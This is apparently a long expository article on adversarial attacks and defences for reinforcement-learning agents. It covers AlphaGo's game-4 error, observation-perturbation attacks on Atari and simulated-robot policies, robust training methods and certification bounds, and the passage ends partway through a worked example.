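# Adversarial examples in reinforcement learning and failures that people cannot check

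## Background: how policies are trained and what makes an action wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Some agents are superhuman at board games, meaning that they beat the best people on average, but they still make gross errors in rare positions. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, made one such error in front of a large audience on 13 March 2016. It had won the first three of five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and made the error in the fourth. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more territory wins.

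At move 78 of the fourth game, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo's reply was a mistake, but at move 79 it still put its chance of winning at around 70%, and that estimate fell steeply only at move 87, according to messages from DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, quoted in NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). AlphaGo resigned at move 180. *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025) reports that the team cancelled its plans for the next day to look for a bug and found none. The program had run as written, and it lost because of what it had learned and how it searched.

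Lee's move may not even have been sound. Michael Redmond, a professional of the top grade, went over the game carefully and became convinced that the wedge didn't work, as Garlock (2016) reported the following day in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. There is similar evidence from KataGo, a later Go program, which keeps a comfortable lead after move 78 in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020). If the move was unsound, an estimate of 70% was reasonable when Lee played it and became badly wrong only after AlphaGo answered. Lee would then have won with a move that a better opponent would have refuted, which shows that a move can beat one particular agent without being strong play in general.

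Similar lapses had occurred before. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, said in the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that in around one game in five the program developed what the team called a delusion, a hole in its knowledge that persisted for tens of moves. He had predicted a score of 4–1 before the match based on that figure.

### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning has an exact standard for calling an action a mistake. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) use the example of an agent that learns to land a spaceship in *Gimitest*, which describes a tool for testing trained agents. The state is the complete situation at a given moment. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, here position, angle, angular velocity and whether the legs touch the ground. An action is something the agent can do, such as firing the main engine. After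 each action, the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and returns a reward, which is a number. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and today it is usually a neural network.

The return is the total reward that the agent collects in one episode, say one landing or one game. Many training methods count later rewards for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

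The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later than another counts for about 37% as much. In Go, the only reward comes at the end, for winning or losing, so discounting matters little.

A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given state, that is, the expected return. A close relative attaches the estimate to an action: Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the best possible policy ever after. This yields a definition of error. The cost of an action is

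max_b Q*(s, b) − Q*(s, a),

the gap between the best available action and the one the agent took. If the gap is zero the action was right, however odd it looked. If it is positive the action was wrong, even if the agent got away with it.

For a two-player game, "best possible" has to mean best against an opponent who also plays perfectly. A move in Go is then an error only if it turns a won game into a lost one, and no move can be an error in a position that is already lost. This definition is stricter than what spectators mean by a mistake. During the match, commentators noticed AlphaGo playing moves that gave up points for nothing. Irpan (2016) pointed out that a program that maximises its chance of winning takes no account of the margin. Either the search failed to detect that such a move lowered the chance of winning, or the program gave away points it didn't need, and an observer can't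 tell which from the outside.

### Self-play and tree search

Nobody can compute Q* for Go, so programs learn approximations. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) recounts how DeepMind began AlphaGo's by training a policy to predict about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. This policy alone won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program. It then played over a million games against earlier versions of itself, and updates made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This training, called self-play, raised its win rate against Pachi to 85%.

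DeepMind trained the value network next. Ideally, it would estimate the chance of winning against the best possible opponent, but, as Dean notes, no games exist from which a network could learn this directly. DeepMind instead had the policy play another 30 million games against itself and trained the network to predict the winner from one position in each game. The network therefore learned to estimate how a position turns out when AlphaGo's policy plays both sides. If neither side ever finds a certain kind of wedge, the estimate doesn't account for it.

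*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced a successor, AlphaZero, which used no human games and started from random play. Its single network, with parameters θ, takes a position s and returns (p, v) = f_θ(s), where p is the policy, a list of probabilities over moves, and v is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the game's result.

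Before each move, the program runs a tree search made up of many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a sequence of possible moves. At every step it favours a move that has few visits so far, a high probability under p, and a high average value over the positions already reached through it. The network scores the new position at the end of the sequence, and the program includes that score in the averages of the moves that led there. After the simulations, the program uses the visit counts to choose its move, normally the one with the most visits.

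Suppose the policy gives one move 60% and another 5%. The search looks mostly at the first. If the positions behind it score badly, its average sinks and visits drift to the second, so that the search ends up recommending a move which the policy alone would have passed over. It corrects the value function too, since a score taken ten moves further on is often more reliable than one taken now. Training then feeds these corrections back into the network by minimising

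l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the actual result of the game (+1, 0 or −1) and π is the distribution over moves that the search produced. The first term moves the predicted result closer to z, the second moves the policy closer to π, and the third keeps the parameters small.

The scheme's weakness is that the policy determines which moves the search examines. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, contrasts it with the older minimax approach, which tries every move because a harmless-looking one may begin a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, the kind described above, samples moves and skips some by design. Google put the chance of a human playing Lee's move 78, a wedge, at 1 in 10,000. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude, a strong British amateur on a Go forum, inferred that the program would hardly have examined the wedge before Lee played it. This plausibly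 explains why AlphaGo did not anticipate the move, but it explains the bad reply less well, because the stone was already on the board when AlphaGo searched for move 79.

AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a world-champion program. At Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, its immediate predecessor. The match had no draws, and in a game without draws one colour must have a forced win from the empty board. Nobody knows which colour that is, but AlphaZero lost 19 games with one and 21 with the other. So it lost at least 19 games from a theoretically won starting position and made at least one true error in each, though nobody can say which move it was.

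Silver thought that more self-play removes such errors, because an agent that misjudges a position plays on and loses, and the loss corrects its estimate. In Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, he said that the team had a collection of 100 delusional positions and that the fully trained AlphaZero understood all of them correctly. This is evidence that training fixes known errors. It is weaker evidence about new ones, because no one had chosen those positions by searching for AlphaZero's own failures.

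On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Silver agreed that correcting some errors introduces others. He said progress would still lead to perfect play in the end if the system could store every state of the game in a big table. But Go has about 10^170 states, so a network has to share its parameters among them, and adjusting it for one position changes its output for others. Silver also predicted that a version of AlphaZero with more computing power would beat the old one 100 games to nil, and that a later version would beat that one by the same score. A program could win all of those games and still have a weakness that its predecessor never happens to exploit. KataGo, which was built on the same general plan and is stronger than any human, lost to opponents trained to exploit its handling of cyclic groups of stones.

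### From misread images to wrong actions

The term "adversarial example" comes from image recognition. It means an input chosen to make a trained system err, often an ordinary input with a small change. In the classic case, an attacker adds a faint pattern to a photograph. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier names the wrong object.

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* why faint patterns can have large effects. Suppose a system's output is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most a tiny amount ε. By raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, the attacker can increase the output by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each change has a negligible effect, but the effects add up across thousands of pixels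 because they all push the output in the same direction. Neural networks are not linear, but over short distances they are often close enough to linear for this method to work.

A classifier's error is easy to identify because anyone can check that the altered photograph still shows a cat. An agent's errors are harder to identify, partly because they affect what happens next. Misreading one picture does not change the next picture a classifier receives, but a wrong action moves an agent into a different state, perhaps one it seldom met in training, where its next choice is less reliable. After its bad reply at move 79, AlphaGo chose several more moves based on a false estimate. An agent can also take a wrong action, recover, and collect the same return as it would have without the error.

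Two actions can also be equally good. In a video game such as Pong, moving the paddle up or down may make no difference while the ball is at the far end of the screen. An attacker who flips the agent's choice at that moment has changed an action without causing an error, so a count of changed actions overstates the damage.

The main difference from image classification is that often nobody knows the correct answer. A picture of a cat has the label "cat", but an agent's correct action is whichever has the highest Q*. Huang and colleagues needed a correct answer to compute their attacks, so they used the action the policy preferred on the unaltered input, writing that "we assume the policy performs well at the task." They measured harm by the game score. This approach is sensible for a well-trained Atari player, but it cannot reveal a state in which the policy's preferred action was already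 wrong, which is the sort of error AlphaGo made.

### Why rarity does not protect

Training minimises an average error over states, Σ d(s)·ℓ(s), where ℓ(s) is the size of the error in state s and d(s) is how often that state occurs in the training games. A state that occurs once in ten million positions contributes almost nothing to the sum, so training does little to correct the network's errors there.

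An adversary isn't bound by d(s). It looks for the worst state it can bring about. Say an agent errs in 1 of every 100,000 positions that come up in ordinary play, and makes 100 decisions a game. If the errors fall independently, the chance that a game contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. Someone who watched 500 ordinary games would, with a probability of about 61%, see no error at all. (If errors come in runs, as AlphaGo's did, even fewer games contain one.) Now give the opponent one of those bad positions and a way of leading the agent there. The error may then occur in nearly every game. The agent is exactly as good as it was; only the distribution of positions has changed.

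To steer an agent into a mistake, the opponent must find a position that the agent plays badly and be able to reach it while the agent chooses half the moves. This is much easier if the agent is fixed, because a sequence that worked once tends to work again. Researchers call an opponent trained for this purpose an adversarial policy, and they call the agent it plays against the victim. A human in a five-game match has far less information about the agent's weaknesses. In the third game, Lee steered AlphaGo into a double ko, a repetitive kind of position that no earlier Go program had dealt with correctly, but by Silver's account AlphaGo handled it perfectly.

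### Who can say that an action was wrong

In software testing, a test oracle is a way to decide whether a program's output is correct. For the spaceship in the example by Gross and colleagues, the oracle is a simple check of whether the ship landed without crashing or running out of fuel. Other programs have no such check, or only one that is impractical to use. Testers call this the oracle problem, and Elaine Weyuker wrote about it in 1982. The problem is awkward for a superhuman agent because the people who would naturally judge it are less skilled than the agent. AlphaGo's programmers said they weren't good enough at Go to test its weaknesses.

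Experts could not always help either. In the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report, Hassabis recalled that during the second game professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning, while AlphaGo's estimate grew steadily more confident. In the fifth game, AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 after which a group of its own stones died. Fan Hui, a professional with access to the program's data, asked whether this was another critical blunder. In *Challenge Match*, he reports that the estimated chance of winning had barely changed and concludes that the program was not confused in the way it had been in game 4. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, wrote of an early move that looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective. According to Silver, the team was convinced until the last few moves that it was watching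 a second delusion, but AlphaGo won the game.

The evidence is not enough to support Silver's conclusion that one has to trust a system once it judges better than its designers. The steady estimate came from the agent itself, and in game 4 its estimate had also stayed high for several moves after the fatal reply. The win doesn't show that move 58 was right, because Lee made what Fan calls a tremendous blunder soon afterwards, and the agent could have won despite a bad move. For the people in the room, move 58 was played in an unverifiable state, meaning that no available judge could say whether the action was right.

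Researchers who study such agents have to put something in the missing judge's place. They have used:

- the simulator's score, which drops when an attack does harm;
- a proof that no input within a stated range can make the policy break a stated rule;
- the result of a game, when the agent loses to an opponent it ought to beat;
- a stronger program, which examines the agent's move and rates another far higher;
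- an exact solution, from a solver or table that gives the provably correct result;
- a consistency rule, which catches two answers that can't both be right (metamorphic testing is the software tester's name for this);
- a failure count, where failures such as crashes are plain to see and the open question is how often they happen.

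## Experiments that alter what an agent observes

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five things an attacker can tamper with to make a trained agent fail: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy. Attacks on observations most resemble the altered photograph. They leave the game or simulated robot unchanged and slightly alter the picture or sensor readings that the agent receives.

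These experiments do not need an expert to judge the agent's actions, because the simulator records the score and the agent's performance on unaltered pictures provides a standard for comparison. Suppose an agent wins at Pong 21–0 when it receives the true picture and loses 0–21 when it receives a slightly altered one. The ball and paddles followed the same rules both times, so a better result was possible in the second game, and the agent must have made errors that lost it points.

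### One step along the gradient

In an attack on a neural network, the gradient plays the part that the weights play in a weighted sum of pixels. Huang and colleagues computed

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

and added η to the observation x. Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the policy's probabilities over actions. The loss J is low when y puts nearly all its weight on the preferred action. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one number per pixel, the rate at which J rises as that pixel gets brighter. Shifting every pixel in the direction that raises J therefore draws probability away from the action the policy preferred.

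Huang and colleagues needed an extra step to attack one of the training methods they tested, the deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN estimates a Q-value for every action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore turned the Q-values into probabilities to calculate the attack, without changing the agent.

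They also compared three ways of limiting the perturbation:

- no pixel may change by more than ε;
- the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε√d, where d is the number of pixels;
- the changes may not add up to more than εd, in which case the attacker spends this budget on the few pixels with the most influence.

An observation consisted of the last four frames of the game, each 84 by 84 pixels, so d was 28,224. Pixel values ran from 0 for black to 1 for white, so with ε = 0.001 the budget εd was about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. In one Pong example, an attack of this type drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

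The experiments covered four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three training methods: DQN, and TRPO and A3C, which adjust the policy directly. In many cases a change of at most 0.001 per pixel cut the return by half or more. Nobody could notice a change that small, and it is lost to rounding when the picture is saved as an ordinary 8-bit image, where one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004. The attacker therefore has to alter the numbers inside the program, after it has converted the picture. At a given ε, the attacks that concentrated on a few pixels did the most harm, and DQN policies were more fragile than the others.

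Calculating the gradient requires the network's parameters. To test attackers without them, Huang and colleagues calculated perturbations against one policy and applied them to another that had learned the same game. The attack weakened somewhat when the two policies differed only in their random starting point, and more when they also came from different training methods. Even then, it lowered the return significantly in most games. When the attack changed only a few pixels, using a different training method made hardly any difference in most cases. Policies trained separately on the same game therefore share much of the weakness.

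### Choosing the moment

Altering every frame wastes much of the effort, since in many frames the agent's choice makes no difference. Lin and colleagues, also in 2017, attacked only some of the frames. According to He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, their attacker uses a value function to compare the best and the worst action, in essence

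max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a),

and strikes when the gap is large. This gap is the cost of the worst available action, so a few well-timed changes can do much of the damage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, describe another element of the same work, a generative model that plans a series of misreadings to lure the agent to a state the attacker has picked in advance.

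In tests by He and colleagues on the game Breakout, a DQN agent averaged 356 points without interference. When the attackers had full access to the agent's network, its average fell to 34 points under the gradient-sign attack on every frame and 58 under the timed attack. When they had to work from a substitute policy, the timed attack did more damage, cutting the average to 68 points, compared with 118 for the gradient-sign attack.

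### The attacker's problem as a decision process

A single gradient step aims for the largest immediate change in the agent's choice. What matters to the return is where the agent ends up, and for that the attacker has to plan. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues gave the problem a formal shape, which they call the state-adversarial decision process. It adds an attacker ν and, for every state s, a set B(s) of readings that the attacker may substitute for it. One step runs as follows:

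1. The environment is in state s.
2. The attacker picks a reading ŝ = ν(s) from B(s).
3. The agent chooses an action a from π(·|ŝ), as if ŝ were the true state.
4. The environment pays the reward and moves on according to a and the true state s.

In the experiments B(s) is usually a box: every number in the reading may be off by at most ε. For a fixed policy, the value under the worst possible attacker satisfies

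V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where p(s′|s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to s′, and R is the reward. Without the minimum, and with s in place of ŝ, this is the ordinary equation for a policy's value. Starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly leads to the one solution, so in a small problem the worst case can be worked out exactly.

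Choosing a policy is harder when an attacker can alter what the agent observes. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state example in which the policy that would be best without an attacker earns nothing, because the attacker can always show it a state that calls for a different action. A policy that acts at random still earns something, since its choice doesn't depend on what it observes. They also proved that sometimes no policy is best in every state, because doing better from one state means doing worse from another.

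An attacker facing a fixed agent can treat the agent as part of the environment. The attacker's action is the false reading ŝ, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods can train the attacker. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the same group (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trained a network that outputs a perturbation, which their program trims to fit B(s). The attack, known as SA-RL, needs no gradients from the agent, only the ability to run it many times.

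They illustrated the idea on a grid with one target and several traps. Without interference, the agent reached the target every time. By shifting the agent's apparent position by one cell, the attacker could send it into a trap over and over, so that its total reward fell without limit. The agent stored its policy in a table, so a neural network's odd response to faint patterns can't explain this failure. The policy failed because it was perfect only for an agent that knows where it is.

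In a later attack, PA-AD, a trained attacker chooses the direction in which to push the victim's behaviour, and a gradient step finds the false reading that pushes it that way. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, ran both attacks on simulated walking robots. The agents were trained with PPO, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. They received joint angles, velocities and similar readings, and earned reward mainly for moving forward.

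| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.075 | 3081 | 2923 | 79 | 823 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.05 | 4662 | 4628 | 719 | 336 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5048 | 4463 | −213 | −69 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.15 | 5381 | 5329 | −1398 | −3107 |

Random noise within the same limits lowers the Ant's return by about 1%, so the harm comes from how the perturbation is chosen, not from its size. The negative returns are consistent with what Zhang and colleagues saw in 2021 on the same kinds of robot, where earlier attacks brought the Ant and the HalfCheetah to a halt and the learned attack made them run backwards. Neither attack is stronger on all four robots, so a return measured under attack is an upper limit on the worst-case return, and a better attack may lower the return further.

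### Training agents to resist

Attacking an agent during training, as engineers do with image classifiers, often fails to protect it. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half the training steps of a Hopper agent in 2020, it hardly learned to hop. It collected a reward of 174 without any attack, compared with 3168 for an ordinary agent, and 42 under the strongest attack. In Pong, a DQN agent trained this way scored about 10 points on unaltered frames but still lost every point under attack.

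Their alternative starts from a theorem. Let D_TV be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. Then the most that an attacker can take from a policy's value, in any state, is at most

α · max over s, and over ŝ in B(s), of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R_max,

where R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute terms. If the policy acts almost alike on all readings in B(s), the attacker can't achieve much. As a guarantee the bound is weak. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times R_max, while the discounted rewards can never add up to more than 100 times R_max. The theorem consequently limits the damage only if the action probabilities shift by less than about 1%. Its use is to suggest what to train for.

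Zhang and colleagues accordingly added a smoothness penalty to the training objective, in outline

Σ_s max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

with a measure of difference D suited to each training method. For a DQN, the penalty grows when some reading in B(s) lets another action overtake the preferred one. Finding the worst ŝ exactly is too expensive, so they either searched for it with noisy gradient steps or calculated an upper limit on the difference. The upper limit can also certify that no allowed reading changes a given action.

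The results were much better than those of plain adversarial training. On Humanoid, a simulated body with arms and legs, the defended agent's score fell from 6624 to 6074 under the strongest of five attacks at ε = 0.075, while an ordinary agent's fell from 5271 to 884. In Pong, with each pixel allowed to change by one grey level, the defended DQN agent kept all 21 points. In the game BankHeist, the ordinary agent's score fell from 1308 to 56 and a defended agent's from 1245 to 1006.

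The penalty discourages the agent from acting differently near s than it does in s, whether or not the action it prefers in s is right. Where that action is a blunder, the penalty trains the agent to make the same blunder throughout B(s).

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2021. They trained the agent and the attacker in alternation and gave the agent a memory. An agent can't tell where it is from one false reading, but if it remembers its earlier readings and actions, it can often work out that the latest reading doesn't fit. On the grid with the traps, a policy that used this history withstood the same attacker that defeated the tabular policy.

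### Robustness at the price of performance

The three-state example suggests that an agent may have to give up some skill to become robust. Li and colleagues argue that this trade-off is avoidable if no false reading in B(s) changes which action is best. Under that assumption, a policy exists that is optimal both with and without an attacker.

In practice, training for the best return against the strongest attacker lost between 32% and 72% of the return that ordinary training achieved on clean readings. The proposed explanation is that training gets stuck before it reaches the best policy. Gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, and a strong attacker lowers the return of fragile policies so much that training cannot pass through them to reach a better robust policy. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training got stuck at a poor policy from about a third of the starting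 policies.

Their method, BARPO, weakens the attacker during training. This attacker picks the reading that changes the action probabilities most, rather than the most harmful one. BARPO also mixes in some ordinary training. The next table gives the return on clean readings and the lowest return under six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD. The figures for the last two methods in the table are for the median agent of 17.

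| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Strongest attacker in training | Smoothness penalty | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3518 / 1286 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4875 / 997 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 4780 / 1443 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 5367 / 2355 | 5024 / 2825 |

BARPO loses little return on clean readings and performs best under attack, but attacks still reduce the Ant's return by 44% and the Hopper's by 64%. The Ant that trained against the strongest attacker loses under 4%, but its return before the attack is less than a third of the ordinary agent's, so the small loss doesn't mean it performs well.

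The smoothness penalty's results also show how much a defence's apparent robustness depends on the attacks available when it was tested. The Walker2d agent trained with the penalty still scored 2775 under the strongest attack from 2020, but the later PA-AD attack reduced its score to 997.

### Attacks with a memory

SA-RL and PA-AD choose each perturbation from the current state. He and colleagues trained an attacker that also uses the past. Its network, a transformer of the sort used for text, reads the recent states, actions and perturbations over three windows of different lengths, so that one false reading can build on the previous ones. They trained it on 40,000 recorded episodes of simpler attacks. To favour the perturbations that worked, they estimated an advantage for each one,

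A = Q(s, a, δ) − V(s, a),

which is how much more a perturbation δ achieves for the attacker than could be expected in that situation. Because such estimates can be wildly wrong for situations missing from the recordings, they used A/(1 + λ|A|), which stays close to A when A is small and can never exceed 1/λ.

In Breakout, four agents trained by different methods averaged between 356 and 427 points without an attack. With the Euclidean length of the perturbation limited to 1.5, the attack reduced their averages to between 6 and 8. An earlier attack did equally well against the DQN agent, but the best earlier attack on the PPO agent left it with 34 points. Without access to the agents' networks, the new attack reduced the averages to between 20 and 28 points, while the best competing attacks reduced them to between 41 and 48. The results for another game, Qbert, deserve less trust because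 every average without access is identical, to the last digit, to the corresponding average with access, which is very unlikely if the experiments were separate.

In a football simulator, the limit was 2.0. Gradient attacks often made the player with the ball lose control of it, whereas the new attack tended to make that player pass to an opponent.

He and colleagues also attacked defended agents in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. A DQN agent with the smoothness penalty scored 18.9 without interference and 17.4 under the gradient-sign attack, but −8.2 under the new attack. Zhang and colleagues reported a perfect 21, but they limited the permitted changes differently. One grey level in each of 28,224 pixels adds up to a Euclidean length of about 0.66. If He and colleagues also measure brightness from 0 to 1, their limit is more than twice as large, and the attack can go outside the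 set B(s) for which the defence was designed. The penalty still helped, since an undefended agent fell to −21. PA-AD did more harm than the new attack to the defended A3C agent.

Defending an agent by filtering its observations takes less computation than retraining it. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) tested this defence in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, using a simulated motorway on which a DQN agent changes lane, speeds up or slows down. The gradient-sign attack cut the agent's mean reward from 30.63 to 5.87 and raised its collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50. They passed each false reading through three filters. One adds random noise, one is a small network that reconstructs normal readings, and one keeps only the main patterns of variation. Each filter alone halved the collision rate but recovered hardly any of the lost reward.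 Averaging the three outputs gave a reward of 18.38 and a collision rate of 0.09. On an easier task, merging into traffic, the averaged filters restored the reward to 11.49, compared with 11.93 before the attack.

These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker calculated the perturbation against the policy without its filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could include them in the calculation, or train an attack against the whole system. Given the experience with the smoothness penalty, the defence would then probably protect less.

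### Changes that need no attacker

A box around the true reading is convenient for mathematics, but the errors of a real sensor may look quite different. A camera may sit slightly crooked, or the light may change. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on changes of this sort: brightness and contrast, blur, small rotations and shifts, a change of perspective, and the artefacts of image compression. None of them uses any information about the policy. The measure was

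I = (score without change − score with change) / (score without change − lowest score),

so that 1 means total collapse.

Ordinary agents were very fragile. Rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees in BankHeist had an impact of 0.997. In JamesBond, shifting the picture by one pixel had an impact of 0.865, compared with 0.451 for a perturbation computed against that agent specifically. Many of the natural changes also altered the picture less than the computed perturbations did, according to a standard measure that approximates human judgement of similarity.

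Korkmaz then compared ordinary agents with two kinds of robustly trained agents, one of them trained with the smoothness penalty. The robustly trained agents did worse over a wide range of settings for brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. A person playing the game would barely notice a brightness increase of between 3.1 and 20, apparently on the usual scale from 0 to 255, but it made the robustly trained policy's performance collapse almost completely while hardly affecting the ordinary policy's.

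At the stronger settings used for a second comparison, nearly all agents of every kind collapsed, so those results are weak evidence of which kind is more robust. But the agent with the smoothness penalty withstood blur in BankHeist, with an impact of 0.003, compared with 0.983 for the ordinary agent. Robust training can therefore make an agent more fragile to some natural changes but not all.

Korkmaz's explanation is that calculated perturbations mostly add fine detail to the picture, while a change of brightness alters its coarse structure, and training against one leaves the agent exposed to the other. The size of the change may matter too. The penalty covered only changes of up to one grey level per pixel, so it did not train the agent to behave steadily under a uniform shift of even 3.1 grey levels.

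### What a fall in the score depends on

A simulator can score an agent that no human could match, so this method is usable where expert judgement fails. However, the score covers the whole episode and doesn't identify which action was wrong. The method also compares the agent only with itself, so it misses errors that the agent makes on correct readings, as AlphaGo did at move 79, because these lower the score both with and without altered readings.

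People occasionally discover such errors by accident. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the Hopper agent trained against the strongest attacker scored 2101 on unaltered readings and 3156 under one of the attacks meant to lower its score. Some of the false readings must have led it to better actions than the true ones.

These experiments also assume that the right action stays the same when the observation is altered. That is true for somebody who knows the true state, which hasn't changed, but the agent knows only the reading. If two states that call for different actions can produce the same reading, an agent without memory will be wrong in one of them whatever it does, so it is a little unfair to call this a mistake. The problem hardly arises with a change of 0.001 per pixel, since a person would play both pictures the same way. The fake ball in Pong is a harder case, and nobody can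 look at a list of a walking robot's joint angles and say whether an error of 0.15 leaves the situation essentially the same. The forces on the joints vary continuously, so the best action will usually shift at least slightly from one reading to the next. The condition under which Li and colleagues prove that skill and robustness agree can then hold only approximately.

Korkmaz points out that the usual attacks require access to the agent's perception system and details of its training, and the ability to alter observations in real time. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) calls this "impractical in many real-world applications". Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might confuse a self-driving car without any access to its software, but they didn't test it. A Go program is even harder to attack this way, because it receives each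 move as an exact point on the board. An outsider can change its input only by playing legal moves, which is how adversarial policies work.

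## Proofs about trained policies and what they leave out

Attacks give only an upper limit on a policy's worst-case return. A proof guarantees that no attacker who keeps to stated rules can push the return below a given level or change a given action.

### What the theorems assume

Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker can lower a policy's value by at most α·D, where D is the largest change in the action probabilities and α is proportional to 1 + γ/(1−γ)². Their proof treats the attacked agent as a second policy, which does in state s what the original would do if it observed ν(s). It then applies an existing theorem that limits how far the values of two policies can differ. The 1 in α accounts for the immediate loss of reward. The other term, which is far larger when γ is close to 1, accounts for the different states that the changed actions lead to.

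The theorem assumes that the policy is fixed and has no memory, that rewards are bounded, and that the attacker stays inside B(s) and chooses each false reading from the current state alone. Limiting the attacker to the current state doesn't weaken the theorem, because remembering the past doesn't help an attacker against a fixed policy without memory. A more serious limitation is that D is a maximum over all states, including ones the agent never visits. For a DQN agent, D is either 0 or 1, so the theorem is useful only if one can prove that no false reading in B(s) changes the agent's action in any state.

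Zhang and colleagues also showed that there may be no optimal policy against the strongest attacker, a result that applies to policies that use only the current reading. Their example has three states and two actions, A and B, and the attacker can make any state look like any other. B earns the reward in state 1, and A earns it in states 2 and 3. With γ = 0.99, no policy can earn a return above 100. The table gives the return under the strongest attack.

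| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewarded action in each state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A policy earns 100 from states 2 and 3 only if it always chooses A there. If it ever chose B when it read "state 1", the attacker would show it that reading in states 2 and 3 and lower the values of those states. So it must choose A on every reading, and then it earns nothing from state 1, where choosing between A and B by coin toss earns 50.

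"Optimal" here means best from every state at once. Defining an error as a gap in Q* relies on such a policy existing, but against an attacker there may be none. Whether an action was a mistake can then depend on where the episode began. If every episode began in the same state, each policy would have a single worst-case return, and in a problem this small some policy would have the highest one.

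Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, treat such cases as exceptions. They argue that the states in which a small false reading changes the best action can be ignored because their volume is of order ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions. This looks optimistic, because if the best action is "left" in one region and "right" in the next, the states within ε of the shared boundary take up a volume proportional to ε. An attacker may also reach such states often, even if their volume is small.

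Their other result helps explain why skilled agents are so fragile. Ordinary training reduces the average error in an estimate of Q*, but they construct a problem in which that average can be tiny while almost every state still has an adversarial example within reach. If the largest error is tiny, such examples exist only near the boundary.

### Bounding a single decision

Certifying a decision means proving that the policy picks the same action for every reading in B(s). There are too many readings to try one by one, so a verifier calculates bounds on the network's outputs.

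Take a toy version of Pong. The agent receives two numbers, the speed of the ball x₁ and its height above the paddle x₂, and its network calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), Q(up) = h₁, Q(down) = h₂.

The function max(0, z), known as a ReLU, is a standard part of neural networks. On the reading (0.5, 0.2), the network gives "up" a value of 0.7 and "down" a value of 0.3, so the agent moves up with a margin of 0.4. Now let each number be off by at most ε = 0.05. Interval bounds work through the network from input to output:

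1. x₁ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.25.
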